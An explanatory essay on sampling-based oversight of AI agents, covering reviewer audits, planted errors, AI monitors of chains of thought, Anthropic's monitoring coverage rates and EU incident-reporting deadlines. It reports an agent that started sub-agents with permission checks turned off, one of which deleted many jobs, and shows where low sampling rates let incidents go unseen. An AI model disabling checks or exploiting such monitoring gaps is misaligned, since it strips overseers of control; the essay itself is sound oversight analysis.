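Factories have long decided whether to accept a batch of goods by testing a sample, a method known as acceptance sampling. A buyer who receives 10,000 bolts might test 100 at random and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. Under this rule, the buyer would accept a batch with 1% defective bolts 92% of the time, but a batch with 5% defective bolts only 12% of the time. The buyer can make the rule stricter by testing more bolts or allowing fewer defects. A sample of 100 bolts is almost as informative about a batch of 10 million as about a batch of 10,000, which makes the method attractive for reviewing agent actions.

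A buyer can sample a batch of bolts before accepting it, but an agent's actions have usually taken effect by the time anybody samples them, and rejecting a batch of emails doesn't help once they've been sent. A factory also makes its bolts by one steady process, while an agent may spend the morning formatting documents and the afternoon changing a live database. A clean sample from the morning is therefore little evidence about the afternoon, and no evidence about the agent after its next update. Buyers can tolerate a few bad bolts because each costs about the same to replace, but one leaked customer database may do more damage than a thousand of an agent's other mistakes together.

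Acceptance sampling works better where a developer can hold work back. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, whose staff increasingly approve research and code that AI has produced. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it, and on any release that depended on it, until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

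Because the auditors are looking for a common problem, they need only a small sample. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the share were 1%, the auditors would need 459 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to study their work more carefully if they might be audited, since earlier experiments found that people who feel accountable check automated output more. Nobody has yet tested whether the audits would have this effect in an AI company.

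### Testing the people who check

Every estimate from a sample depends on how much harm the reviewers notice. A company can measure this with planted errors like those in Anthropic's trial. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends planting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of past near misses. For cases from the company's own history, someone first has to work out the right answer without time pressure. The company then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

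The share of planted harmful actions that reviewers catch can be used to estimate how many real ones they missed. Suppose reviewers find six real harmful actions in a sample and catch 30 of 50 planted ones, or 60%. The sample probably contained about ten real harmful actions. With only 50 planted cases, the true catch rate could be from about 45% to 74%, so the sample could have contained between about 8 and 13. This correction works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and people can only plant kinds of harm they have already thought of.

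The Gradient Institute also recommends a maximum number of reviews per person, set separately for each level of risk. Companies should track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the work exceeds these limits, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Each company has to find its own limit on daily reviews per reviewer, and a falling catch rate is not always a reason to lower it. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors at 100 reviews a day and 50% at 200. If all the actions are equally risky, the reviewer still stops more harm at 200, because half of 200 is more than 80% of 100. If the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first, the second 100 actions carry less risk, and the lower limit may be better. Companies should therefore measure the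 catch rate separately for each level of risk.

### What AI companies monitor

Companies can also have AI read the records of what agents did and pass the worrying ones to people. This covers far more cases than human sampling and can reveal patterns that don't show in any single action. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI has introduced "universal monitoring" of its internal development and use. The monitoring covers whole sessions, including the reasoning the models write out as they work, known as their chains of thought.

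Anthropic checks some kinds of internal traffic much more than others, and a blog post about its latest Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. The company uses two monitors, one that reads only what the model wrote and one that also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning output from common agent software | Output | All |
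| Reasoning output with signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read. This is large-scale risk-weighted sampling, and it has the weakness described above. According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges independently at that rate, it has a 4% chance of sampling any part of a 20-exchange incident.

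Some activity wasn't monitored at all. Anthropic didn't log one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

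A monitor that has stopped working can look just like one that has found nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors who rated Claude's answers used a version on which an internal setting had turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the log of requests the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. A planted request sent through the system each day could have revealed the gap within a day instead of eleven months.

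Complete records make such searches possible, but a search can still miss relevant transcripts. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some with internet access that an earlier search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. This search found only the same four incidents.

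That is good evidence, though weaker than the number of transcripts suggests. A search that found all four known incidents could still miss up to half of all incidents, and the people who designed this one already knew about those four. Anthropic could check a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over, but even if it found no internet access in 3,000 of them, there could still be up to 472,000 transcripts with internet access.

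To close the gaps in its records, Anthropic plans to log its critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The plan appeared in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it "eyes on everything" and, as of October, set a target of 1 January 2027. Unlike a 0.2% sample, full logs would let investigators go back to any incident, but the AI reading them would still miss some problems, and only random human checks could measure how often.

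Random checks are easy to give up because they usually find nothing. Anthropic used to examine a representative sample of the data and rewards it trains Claude on, to see whether they fitted its principles for the model. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its other reviews hadn't already caught, and a recent repeat found no problems. Stopping may have been a reasonable use of staff time. But Anthropic's roadmap gives no sample size, so outsiders can't work out how high the rate of problems could still be, and the training data will keep changing.

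Regulators see even smaller samples. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers to include at least five random examples from each relevant test in their Model Reports, and more if the AI Office asks. Five examples help an official understand what a test involves, but if the model misbehaves in none of them, that rules out only misbehavior rates above 45%.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

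Some harm is noticed without any sampling, because somebody gets hurt or a system stops working. The Code requires developers to look for these incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them. A serious incident can trigger a new full assessment of the model. The developer must also send the AI Office a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

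| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Developers have to report a power cut sooner than a death, possibly because the deadlines reflect how quickly the damage could spread. A developer that only suspects its model was involved still has to report if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. It then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

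The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, however long ago the incident took place. If a breach happened in January and the developer learned of its model's involvement in August, a report in August would be on time. A developer that monitors less will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The Code partly counters this by requiring developers to monitor their models after release and to keep relevant information before anything goes wrong, since it might otherwise be lost or overwritten.

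Incident reports are a poor guide to how common failures are. Public databases mostly record dramatic cases, such as an agent that deleted a company's live database. The Gradient Institute points out that the subtler failures companies discover internally rarely become public, though they would often be more useful to others. A developer can learn from incident reports that something needs attention, but still needs a random sample to estimate how often it happens.

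### How long a mistake stays reversible

Later review suits actions that can still be undone, and reviewers need the authority to undo them. They should be able to stop an agent, take away its tools and reverse its changes, as the Gradient Institute recommends. They also have to check before it is too late to reverse an action. Suppose a company keeps backups of deleted files for 30 days. Reviewers who check deletions every week can restore any file they find was deleted by mistake, but if they check every 60 days, about half of those files will be gone for good.

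A payment to a fraudster or a leaked password may leave no time to limit the harm. Reviewers who find one in a sample can tell the developer that the filter needs changing, which may prevent the next one, but preventing the first requires a check before the action runs.
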